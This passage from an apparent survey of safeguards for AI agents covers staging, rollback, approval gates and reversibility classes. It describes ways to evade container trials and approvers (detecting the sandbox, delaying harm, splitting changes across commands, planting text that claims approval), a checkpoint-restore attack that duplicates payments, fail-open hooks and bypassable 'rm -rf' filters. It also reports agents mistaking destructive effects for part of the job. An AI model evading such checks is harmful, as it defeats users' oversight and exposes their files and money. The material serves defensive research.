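
### YoloFS

CAPER gives the decision to a separate approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a system that lets the agent check its own work first. YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's files and stages every change until the user commits it. After each command, the agent sees a list of what the command changed and can return to an earlier snapshot.

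If a command reads a secret, staging can't undo that, so YoloFS also controls access to files. When a command tries to open a file that is outside the project and that the user hasn't set a rule for, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. This is more informative than asking about the command, which may not mention the file.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but considered it normal. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

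Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on YoloFS-Ext, which extends these tasks, running both systems inside Claude Code. Harm occurred in 35.3% of dangerous tasks with YoloFS and 6.9% with CAPER. The agent completed 22.5% of the tasks safely with YoloFS and 40.2% with CAPER.

The agent using YoloFS went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it never went back, 33 ended in harm. Undoing the damage therefore worked well, but the agent often didn't realise it should do so. This fits the public reports of file damage by coding agents that Zhong and colleagues collected, in which the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

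The comparison understates what YoloFS can do, because Wu and colleagues rebuilt only the part the agent uses and judged the staged files before any user reviewed them. A careful user might have rejected most of the remaining damage, but would have had to notice one overwritten file among all the legitimate changes.

On SABER, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS, about the same as the 19.7% without approval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials the agent had already sent and couldn't take back. The full version of YoloFS would ask before an agent read a key in the user's home folder, but by default it wouldn't ask about a credentials file inside the project.

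### What a trial in a container can miss

CAPER can only restore what is inside its container, so it turns off the network and reports attempted connections without letting them through. Legitimate commands that install software from the internet will also fail, and the agent will continue from that failure. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to chosen sites, such as software libraries, because downloads go into the container, where CAPER can remove them. But requests to those sites leave the container, and an attacker might hide stolen data in them.

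Turning off the network can also hide harm. If a script needs to download a file before it does anything else, it may stop at the failed connection, and the report won't show what it would have done next.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about CAPER and tries to get around it. Wu and colleagues describe several ways to do so:

- A program could detect the container and behave well there.
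- It could delay the harm. The approver has instructions to look for changes that take effect later, such as a new start-up script. But if such a script gets past the approver and runs when the user next starts the computer, CAPER won't be there to test it.
- An attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. The approver sees the earlier conversation, which may help, but Zhao and colleagues found that agents still broke safety rules over a whole task after a sandbox had checked individual actions.
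- An attacker could plant text in a file or in a command's output, which then becomes part of the effects report. A changed line might claim, for instance, that the user had already approved the deletion. The approver has instructions to treat the report only as evidence, but language models don't always follow such instructions.

The approver can also misread an accurate report, and its decisions may vary between runs. Wu and colleagues ran each system only once on each task, so they couldn't measure this variation. Ordinary software scores the outcomes in YoloFS-Ext by checking the files at the end, but SABER's scoring relies partly on a language model.

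CAPER also covers only shell commands. If an agent changes a file with an editing tool, the approver doesn't see the edit unless a later command uses the file. Wu and colleagues argue that the call for an edit already contains the change, so running it reveals less. The same is true of most tool calls that send an email or make a payment.

### Copies of banks, mailboxes and other services

A container can include everything that determines what "make clean" will delete, but not the supplier's bank. The table shows what a trial would need in order to reveal the harm in different kinds of action.

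| Action | What a trial could show | What else the check would need |
|---|---|---|
| A clean-up script that deletes source code | The missing files | The user's request |
| Emailing the supplier list to a stranger (version A) | The recipient and the attachment, if a substitute mail server records them | The user's request |
| Paying a false account number (version B) | The amount and the account number | A trusted supplier register |
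| Cancelling an order on another firm's website | The cancellation request | That firm's current records and rules, such as its cancellation fees |

For version B, a copy of the bank would reveal the fraud only if it included the bank's customer records.

A trial helps more if the agent pays through a script. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent runs a program called "pay approved invoices". The command doesn't show how many payments the program will make or to whom. A trial could record every attempted payment, and a gate could then compare each account number with the register.

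For services outside the container, Wu and colleagues suggest a program that records each outgoing request and returns a placeholder reply. This would be enough for the email in version A, because the request contains the recipient and attachment. It works less well when the next step depends on the reply. If a script checks the account balance and then decides which invoices to pay, a placeholder balance could lead it to attempt different payments than it would with the real one.

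Researchers already build stand-ins of several kinds, and they differ in what they can reveal:

- Hu and colleagues use controlled, simulated network services in SABER. This keeps tests repeatable and prevents real leaks, but they acknowledge that it limits what the tests can show about effects further along and about how particular services behave.
- In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), every tool call gets an invented reply in the correct format, as if it had succeeded. This suits the purpose, which is to measure whether agents are willing to act on harmful requests. An approver that relied on such replies would never learn that a bank had rejected a payment.
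- *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a language model to imitate tools while training agents. The model has instructions to return an error if the tool doesn't exist or a required detail is missing, such as an email's recipient, and otherwise to invent a realistic result. An invented bank could reject a payment with no account number, but it has no way to know whether the number belongs to the supplier.
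- *Lumen-bench* (2026) replays recorded tool calls on a representative set of data to see what changes. This can correct a mistaken reading of a call. For example, a request to filter job candidates by an improper criterion looks harmful, but it does nothing if the records have no such field.

Replaying calls on realistic data comes closest to what an approver needs, but someone has to keep the data current. GoEx tests its reversals on imitation databases, which have a similar weakness.

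Outside services also remove one of CAPER's advantages, which is that the approved run in a container is the real run. A payment sent to a substitute bank hasn't happened, so the system must still make the real payment after approval. If it reruns the agent or the script, the second run may use a different account number, perhaps because the mailbox has changed. It is safer to hold the exact request that the approver saw and send it unchanged.

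## System tests of staging, rollback and recovery

A system that holds a request until a check passes must also be able to discard the request and any related changes if the check fails. Several groups have built software that does this for agents and tested it on working files and databases, but none used a real bank.

Such tests are rare. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, only the 27 mentioned earlier offer any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored state was corrupted, or what resources it required. Rollback in these 27 can mean restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, or reversing an outside effect such as a payment, so fewer than 27 can reverse an outside effect. The count is imprecise, because two coders who labelled the same sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either marked as having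 rollback. But the survey's searches looked specifically for rollback, so poor searching probably doesn't explain the low number.

Papers that use database terms don't always test recovery. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps each round of work only if it passes validation, and otherwise tries again. The paper reports a 10.6% improvement over other agents, including Claude Code. The benchmarks measure data analysis, so the result doesn't show whether the agent could undo anything outside its workspace.

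### Shadow state and the outbox

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, treats a whole task as one transaction. It intercepts each tool call and handles its effects in one of two ways:

- Local changes, such as edits to files, go into shadow state, a private version of the workspace that only this task can see.
- Outgoing actions, such as emails and payments, wait in an outbox.

Cordon also gives every tool result an identifier and records a link whenever a later step uses that result. In the earlier example of an agent that summarises server logs, the links run from the logs to the summary and on to the message. They show that the message may reveal a secret key even if the exact key no longer appears in it.

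The invoice payment would go through three phases.

1. **Prepare.** The agent reads the three documents and proposes a payment of £4,200. Cordon puts the payment in the outbox with its destination, its contents, its links to earlier results, and its approval status. The agent also marks the invoice as paid in a local ledger file. If the agent reads the ledger again, it sees the invoice as paid, but everyone else still sees it as unpaid.
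2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the ledger change, the payment and the links between them as one unit. If the policy requires approval, it asks a person about that payment.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check passes, Cordon copies the ledger change into the real file and releases the payment. If it fails, Cordon discards the change and cancels the payment, which never left the outbox.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction *T* as

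commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

In words, *T* may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints *Cₜ*, its outgoing actions *E* are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local writes *W* and deletions *D*. The constraints are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. If the bookkeeper cancels the request while the payment is waiting, the payment is no longer valid.

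The design suits version A well. One of Cordon's nine rules for a valid transaction forbids sending secrets to an unauthorised recipient, which would stop the email if the supplier list counted as secret. Another rule prevents untrusted input from justifying sensitive changes, but only local ones. It might stop the agent from saving the false account number in a supplier file, but not from making the payment in version B. To prevent that payment, either the agent's authority would have to name the right account, or the policy would have to compare the number with a trusted register, which Cordon's links, like other provenance records, can't replace.

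Staging is also limited in tasks such as price negotiation, where an agent can't see the supplier's reply until it has sent an offer. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that in such tasks the agent has to act before it can get the evidence, so the best available protection may be to compensate for the action afterwards.

### A crash between approval and dispatch

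A system can't commit changes to local files and outside services in a single step. Cordon can replace its own files all at once, but it then has to contact the bank separately and record the result. If the bookkeeper approves a payment and the computer crashes at about the moment Cordon sends it, the outbox will contain an approved payment with no reply from the bank after the restart. The request may never have left, or the bank may have paid and the reply was lost.

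Trofimov and Novikov describe three mistakes that software can make at this point:

- It sends the payment again, and the supplier receives £8,400.
- It assumes that the payment worked, and the ledger shows the invoice as paid when no money has moved.
- It requests a refund, and the firm receives money back for a payment that never happened.

An ordinary database resolves such doubts with a recovery procedure that all its parts follow. An outside service usually does not take part in such a procedure, so the doubt remains until the service provides a way to settle it.

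One way to make retries safe is to use an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. A bank that supports these keys stores each one with the result of the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. The sender can then retry without knowing whether the first attempt worked.

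Cordon gives each outbox entry an idempotency key. Before committing, it writes a manifest that lists the file changes and outgoing actions to be committed. After a crash, its next step depends on how far the task had got.

| State recorded before the crash | What Cordon does after restarting |
|---|---|
| The transaction was ready, but no commands had run | Aborts it |
| Some commands had run | Asks a person to review it |
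| Validation was under way | Validates it again |
| The manifest was complete | Finishes the local changes if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| An outgoing action was waiting | Keeps it waiting |
| Cordon had recorded an outgoing action as sent | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

These rules are sensible, but they leave one gap. If Cordon crashes after sending a payment but before recording that it was sent, the outbox still lists the payment as waiting. Sending it again is safe only if the bank recognises the key. Trofimov and Novikov therefore credit Cordon with only partial protection against duplicate payments and mistaken refunds, based on its published design. Chen and colleagues did not include a crash at this point in their rollback trials, so there is no measurement of how often this failure would occur.

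### Cordon's tests

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each lead an agent to do something harmful. The five kinds of harm are changing a sensitive file directly, changing one through a command, leaking a secret in a message, leaking one through a command, and deleting many files. In one workflow, an agent investigating a fault in a shop's checkout system runs a routine helper command from a set-up note. The command also adds a line to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Cordon ran the command on a copy, found the change and blocked it.

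| | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing types of defence | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The design of the comparison favours Cordon. Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, and they also wrote the adapters, which imitate types of defence such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. Each of the nine adapters was tested on only the five workflows in its own category. The total of 14 therefore combines results from nine separate defences, and a firm that used several of them together might stop more. The result is good evidence that recorded links and staged changes reveal harms that a check on a single call misses. It is much weaker evidence of how Cordon compares with the best available gates, and none of the five kinds of harm resembles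 a payment to a false account.

All 45 workflows were harmful, so a system that blocked every task would also have stopped all 45. The evidence on false blocks comes from two ordinary benchmarks. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it. The smallest test that could give exactly those scores has 40 runs, and at that size the difference is a single run. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the agent completed 100% of tasks with and without Cordon. These results suggest that Cordon rarely obstructs routine work, but closely matched harmless versions of the 45 workflows, like those used to test CAPER, would have been a harder test.

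A system can also stop an action before commit and ask a person to approve it. In timing tests on the same workflows, Cordon made 45 approval requests when the test was set to approve everything. Mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, of which roughly 12 were spent waiting for approval. When the test was set to reject risky actions, mean time fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early, a reduction that a firm with mostly harmless tasks wouldn't see.

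The rollback tests used five scripted failures, each run three times without a language model. The comparison methods were standard commands in Git, a program for saving and restoring versions of files. All times are medians.

| Method | Rollback | Whole recovery | Differences left behind | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
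| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon's rollback takes only 4.17 milliseconds because it mostly just discards changes that never reached the real files. The whole recovery, which also includes running the failed step and checking that work can continue, took less than a tenth of a second longer with Cordon than with Git. Cordon does more of its work in advance, when it records and stages each change. The time difference hardly matters compared with whether work could continue, which it could in all 15 trials with Cordon. The strongest Git method failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully track.

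These times cover local files only. They don't show how long it would take to recover a payment that Cordon had already released, or whether anyone could recover it.

### Restored agents that pay twice

An idempotency key works only if the retry carries the same key. An ordinary program can save the key and reuse it, but a language model may write a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this when an agent's software saves checkpoints and returns to the latest one after a crash.

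In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference for the payment, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. He can repeat the trick, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

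Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. A second attempt was almost certain because they placed the checkpoint just before the payment, but the trials also showed that the bank's protection failed every time, because the agent never reused its reference.

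They also tested whether an approval could be reused. In their example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to a point when it still held the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion worked in both trials when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Cordon's rules would also help, because they tie each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time.

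Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or stale actions in all of them, including duplicate emails and charges. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers, and looks at those that show intent, such as the amount and the recipient. ACRFence then does one of three things:

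- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the earlier reply without running the call.
- If the call differs in an important way, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
- If the call reuses a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before the call goes ahead.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence yet, so its error rate is unknown. It would probably have difficulty when a supplier sends two genuine invoices for £4,200 each. After a restore, the comparison might mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first and return the old reply, leaving the second invoice unpaid.

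A simpler protection for this case is to have ordinary software create the key from the invoice number, so that a restored agent's second request would carry the same key as its first, whatever the model wrote. Cordon's outbox keeps its keys outside the model, which prevents duplicate payments when an existing entry is retried. But a restored agent could propose the payment again, and if Cordon gave the new entry a new key, the bank would pay twice.

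*Resume Means Resume* (2026) specifies what should happen when an agent stops and resumes, and supports this specification with a machine-checked model. It measures how well five frameworks meet the specification and provides a fix for the part of the software that saves checkpoints.

### Robust Agent Compensation

When an action has already happened, recovery depends on a saga's compensating actions. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, add these to existing agents without changing the agents' code. Their software, RAC, logs every tool call and its result. When a call fails, RAC takes up to three steps:

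1. It retries if the failure looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model to find another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it compensates for every completed step, starting with the most recent, and tells the agent what it has undone.

RAC needs each tool paired with one that reverses it, such as flight booking with flight cancellation. A developer can supply these pairs, the tool's description can include them, or a language model can guess them. Most of the tests relied on the language model.

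Perera and colleagues wrote three tasks with failures that the agent's instructions didn't mention. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4. SagaLLM is an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole task in advance, including the compensating actions.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
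|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs while machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Schedule jobs while machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Book three flights, then cancel two when the third fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did at least as well as the alternatives on every task, but each cell had only three runs. The flight task is the best test of rollback because the agent has to undo two successful bookings. RAC managed this in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. With the weaker model, it also took 15 compensating actions, apparently the average per run, when two cancellations should have been enough. Perhaps the agent kept making new bookings after each rollback. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because SagaLLM's published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

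On τ²-bench, RAC succeeded on 97% of the airline tasks, 100% of the retail tasks and 99% of the telecoms tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for an ordinary agent. A run also counted as a success if the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person without leaving unwanted changes. Without those transfers, the ordinary agent completed only 1% of the telecoms tasks, while RAC completed 99%. In the tests of LedgerAgent, which used different models and no added faults, ordinary agents solved 80% to 91% of the telecoms tasks, so the 1% may be due more to the set-up of the RAC test than to the lack of compensation.

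RAC's design has three weaknesses for payments. The most serious is that if RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing text to the screen, have no opposite, and an error each time would interrupt normal work. But the supplier list emailed outside the firm in version A can't be unsent, and a rollback would skip the email and finish without an error. It would be safer not to treat such tools as harmless, though this would interrupt work more often.

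RAC may also treat a timeout as a temporary failure and retry a payment that the bank has already made. Trofimov and Novikov note that RAC has no idempotency mechanism, so it doesn't protect against any of the three mistakes that can follow a lost reply. Looking for another tool could make things worse. If the agent switched from a bank transfer to a card payment, the bank would probably have no idempotency key to match.

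RAC, like other sagas, usually starts only after an error, so it wouldn't normally reverse the payment in version B. Developers can add a prompt that looks for other mistakes.

Better tool descriptions would help with the first two weaknesses. Many agents discover their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that providers use to describe what their tools do. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. Most descriptions include some of the standard hints, but those hints can't fully express any of the properties that safe recovery needs, such as whether a tool detects repeated requests or can confirm that an earlier one succeeded.

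### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose adding one missing piece of information, which is how far someone can undo a call. Their scale has five classes.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known action with an acceptable result and a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
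| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act without authorisation |

An action is R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the changed state. An email to an outsider is therefore R4, even if the sender can delete it from the server. The classification software rates any call it doesn't recognise as R4.

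The class describes what happens if the call succeeds as requested. A bank transfer that needs the recipient's cooperation to reverse would be at least R3, whoever owns the account. The genuine payment and the one in version B get the same class, so the scale can only ensure that a person sees both.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 as R0, meaning that the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 as R4 and only 31 as R1. If these labels are roughly right, undo is possible for only a small share of the tools that can do damage.

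They then compared their labels with the tools' own MCP hints, which can indicate whether a tool only reads data, destroys anything or affects the outside world. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 had hints that implied a different class from the registry's. The implied class was more cautious for 85 tools and less cautious for 33. For 20 tools, an agent that followed the hints would have acted without the approval that the registry required. The hints for ten tools implied that they only read data, although the registry labels them irreversible. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints corresponds to R2.

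These differences aren't error rates, since the registry may also be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with help from an AI system, and Sufi was its only reviewer. He rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Even so, only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. The disagreement was greatest in R1, the class of tools that agents may use without asking. He kept one of its 31 tools there and moved the other 30 to a higher class. The registry therefore needs independent reviewers before anyone relies on it to decide which actions an agent may take alone.

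A single label for each tool may be too simple. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what an approval gate based on the classes would have done in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and τ²-bench. The gate requires approval for any call in R2 or above. It also treats a call that could send data out as R4 if the agent has already read data in the same session, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared the gate with a simple rule that requires approval for any call that changes something.

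| | Simple rule | Gate with reversibility classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack actions held for approval | 18 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Approval requests in 1,209 runs with no attack | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions with only nine extra requests. All 11 were caught because the gate treated opening a web page as a possible way to send data, since an agent can put stolen text in the address it requests. When the gate treated web pages as ordinary reading, it also caught 18 of 29. A simple rule that treated opening a web page as a possible way to send data might have done just as well, so the result is better evidence for watching web requests than for using the five classes.

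The 29 actions also leave out some successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in 47 of the recorded runs, but in 18 of those the researchers couldn't tell which action had achieved the attacker's goal. The replay also had no one to answer the requests, so it shows that a person would have had a chance to refuse, but not whether they would have done so.

Both rules would send requests to a person very often, about 1.6 times per run on average. Of the 770 runs with no attack in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 (15%) would have finished under the gate without a request.

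### Undo that erases a colleague's work

Even a class R1 change can be hard to undo if someone else has since edited the same file. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried three ways to remove the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they tested, which had different characters and line endings.

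| What the colleague did | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

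Restoring the saved file returns exactly the original contents, so a test that checks only those contents would pass even if the restore erased a colleague's later work. This is a reason for caution about rollback results in general. Cordon's 15 trials checked for leftover differences and whether the agent could continue, but they included no colleague whose work a rollback might erase. Cordon's shadow state should reduce this risk before commit, since nobody else can build on changes they can't see.

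The same loss occurred in Git and in SQLite, a small database program. In one Git trial, the agent saved a new version of a project, and a colleague then saved another on top of it. The usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's. In another, the agent saved a version that completed a merge of two lines of work. Undoing this restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. In SQLite, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its original state but destroyed the colleague's row.

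A guarded undo first checks whether the data is still as the agent left it, and makes no change if it isn't. This protected the colleague's version in Git, though the researchers didn't try a guarded undo on the merge. For a database record, it can be a single command that restores the old value only if the agent's value is still there. In the SQLite trials, that command restored the old value when a colleague had changed a different record, and made no change when the colleague had changed the same one.

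These were small, scripted trials with two versions of the data for each Git and SQLite case, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to expose particular weaknesses. The trials show that the losses can happen, but not how often. The edits also happened one after another, so the trials don't show what happens if a colleague saves a change at the same moment as the undo.

A guarded undo can leave an attacker's change in place. Suppose the agent copies the false account number into the supplier register, and a colleague then corrects the telephone number in the same record. If the guard checks the whole record, it will block the undo because the record has changed. This preserves the colleague's correction, but the false account number also stays in the register, and other agents may send payments to it until a person fixes the record.

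## Evidence from products in use: approvals, alerts and incidents

When a guarded undo finds a conflict, it leaves the problem for a person to resolve. Many commercial gates also send actions to a person when their rules can't settle them. Products in use provide some evidence of how people handle these requests, but most of it comes from companies describing their own software, and outsiders have checked little of it.

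### Gates that companies now offer

Many agent frameworks provide hooks, points where the agent's software pauses and runs a program that the user or an administrator has chosen. *Hooks reference* documents those in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before a tool call, Claude Code sends the hook the tool's name, its full arguments and the location of the conversation's transcript, which may lack the latest messages. The hook can block the call, allow it or refer it to the user. If the hook returns nothing, the call goes through the usual permission checks.

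By default, if the hook's program crashes, is missing or exceeds its time limit (usually ten minutes), Claude Code continues as if the hook had not blocked the call. A program can block a call by returning an explicit denial or by ending with exit code 2. Exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure, normally doesn't block the call on its own. A mistyped file path can therefore disable a firm's policy, with only an error notice to show it. Since version 2.1.295, a setting called "onFailure" can make such failures block the call, but someone has to turn it on.

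How well the hook works also depends on its program. One of Anthropic's examples blocks any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The same command written as "rm -fr" would get past it. The example shows how hooks work and isn't a recommended policy, but rules that match text often have gaps like this.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, sits between an agent and its MCP tool servers. It checks each call's tool and arguments against written rules, then allows the call, denies it or requires approval. Microsoft says the check usually takes less than a millisecond. In the company's internal test, the violation rate was still 26.67% with safety instructions in the prompt, which is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. The announcement doesn't give the rate with the toolkit switched on, so it doesn't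 show how much the toolkit helps. The toolkit also checks calls one at a time and can't yet recognise a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

Google's version uses a language model to judge calls against rules that administrators write in plain English, which Google Cloud calls semantic governance policies. Google's gateway intercepts the reply from the agent's model before the agent can act on it. The judge receives the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools, the rules and the proposed call. It allows the call only if the call fits the request and breaks no rule. In Google's example, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the system blocks an $89 refund that a customer requested.

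This should stop the email in version A of the invoice attack, because the bookkeeper asked only for a payment. In version B, the payment fits the request, so the gate would need access to the supplier register and a rule about approved accounts. If the chat history includes tool results, planted text could also reach the judge.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for gates based on signed credentials. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the specification's main implementation. Each agent has a "passport" that lists what it may do and its limits, such as a maximum payment. If the authorisation service is unavailable, the gate denies the agent's tool call. Operators can choose to allow such calls while developing or migrating a system, and the log records that choice.

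| Gate | What it can use | If it fails or is unreachable | Log-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook | Tool, arguments, transcript (possibly out of date) | The call continues, unless the user has chosen to block it | The user can write one |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Tool, arguments, agent's identity | The announcement doesn't say | The announcement doesn't mention one |
| Google's semantic governance | Request, chat history, tools, rules, proposed call | The overview doesn't say | The overview doesn't mention one |
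| Open Agent Passport | Tool, arguments, passport | Denies the call by default | Lists an audit-only level |

The first and last rows can conflict. The Open Agent Passport connects to Claude Code through the hook described above. If the connecting program never starts, it can't return a denial, and Claude Code lets the call continue by default. A firm that wants the gate to fail closed has to check every link between the agent and the policy.

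Uchibeke also reports a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest one. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so it would have blocked legitimate payments too. The contest shows that persuading the model didn't change the gate's decision, but not that a gate can stop fraud while letting the agent do useful work.

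### Running a gate in log-only mode

Claude Code's hooks can support a log-only rollout. Anthropic gives an example hook that adds a line to a log file whenever the agent uses its memory tools, without blocking anything. A firm could extend this hook to check each action against its rules, record what it would have blocked, and return no decision. Staff would then review the log and turn on the rules that were rarely wrong.

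The size of a trial limits how low a false-block rate it can establish. If a rule blocks none of 3,000 harmless calls, its actual false-block rate is probably below about 0.1%. A firm that makes 100,000 calls a day could still see up to 100 false blocks a day from that rule.

The firm can learn almost nothing about missed attacks from a trial of this size. If ten calls in every 100,000 are harmful, 3,000 calls would contain 0.3 harmful ones on average. The firm would have to test for misses separately, with planted attacks or known past mistakes. Log-only mode also can't show how an agent would respond to a block, for example by finding a safer method or trying the same action again.

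The agent's call continues whether a hook is log-only or broken, so it is worth adding a harmless test call that should always appear in the log.

### How people respond to approval requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, because most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

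Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. By August, the approval rate was 97%. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published totals imply the following overlap.

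| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person reviewing everything the classifier had allowed would have caught only six of the remaining 116 dangerous commands. The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files or money to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, the decline during a session is hard to explain without fatigue and suggests adding more prompts can make each one less useful. The approval gate that Waghmare and Sufi replayed on recorded runs would have sent about 1.6 requests per run.

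Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a language model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so people who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

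### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with the classifier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that auto mode became the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan in version 2.1.283. A project's settings file can't switch it on, so downloading someone else's code doesn't change how much freedom the agent has.

Anthropic describes three routes for a tool call. Read-only tools, and some that the user has approved in advance, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later and restore earlier versions. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

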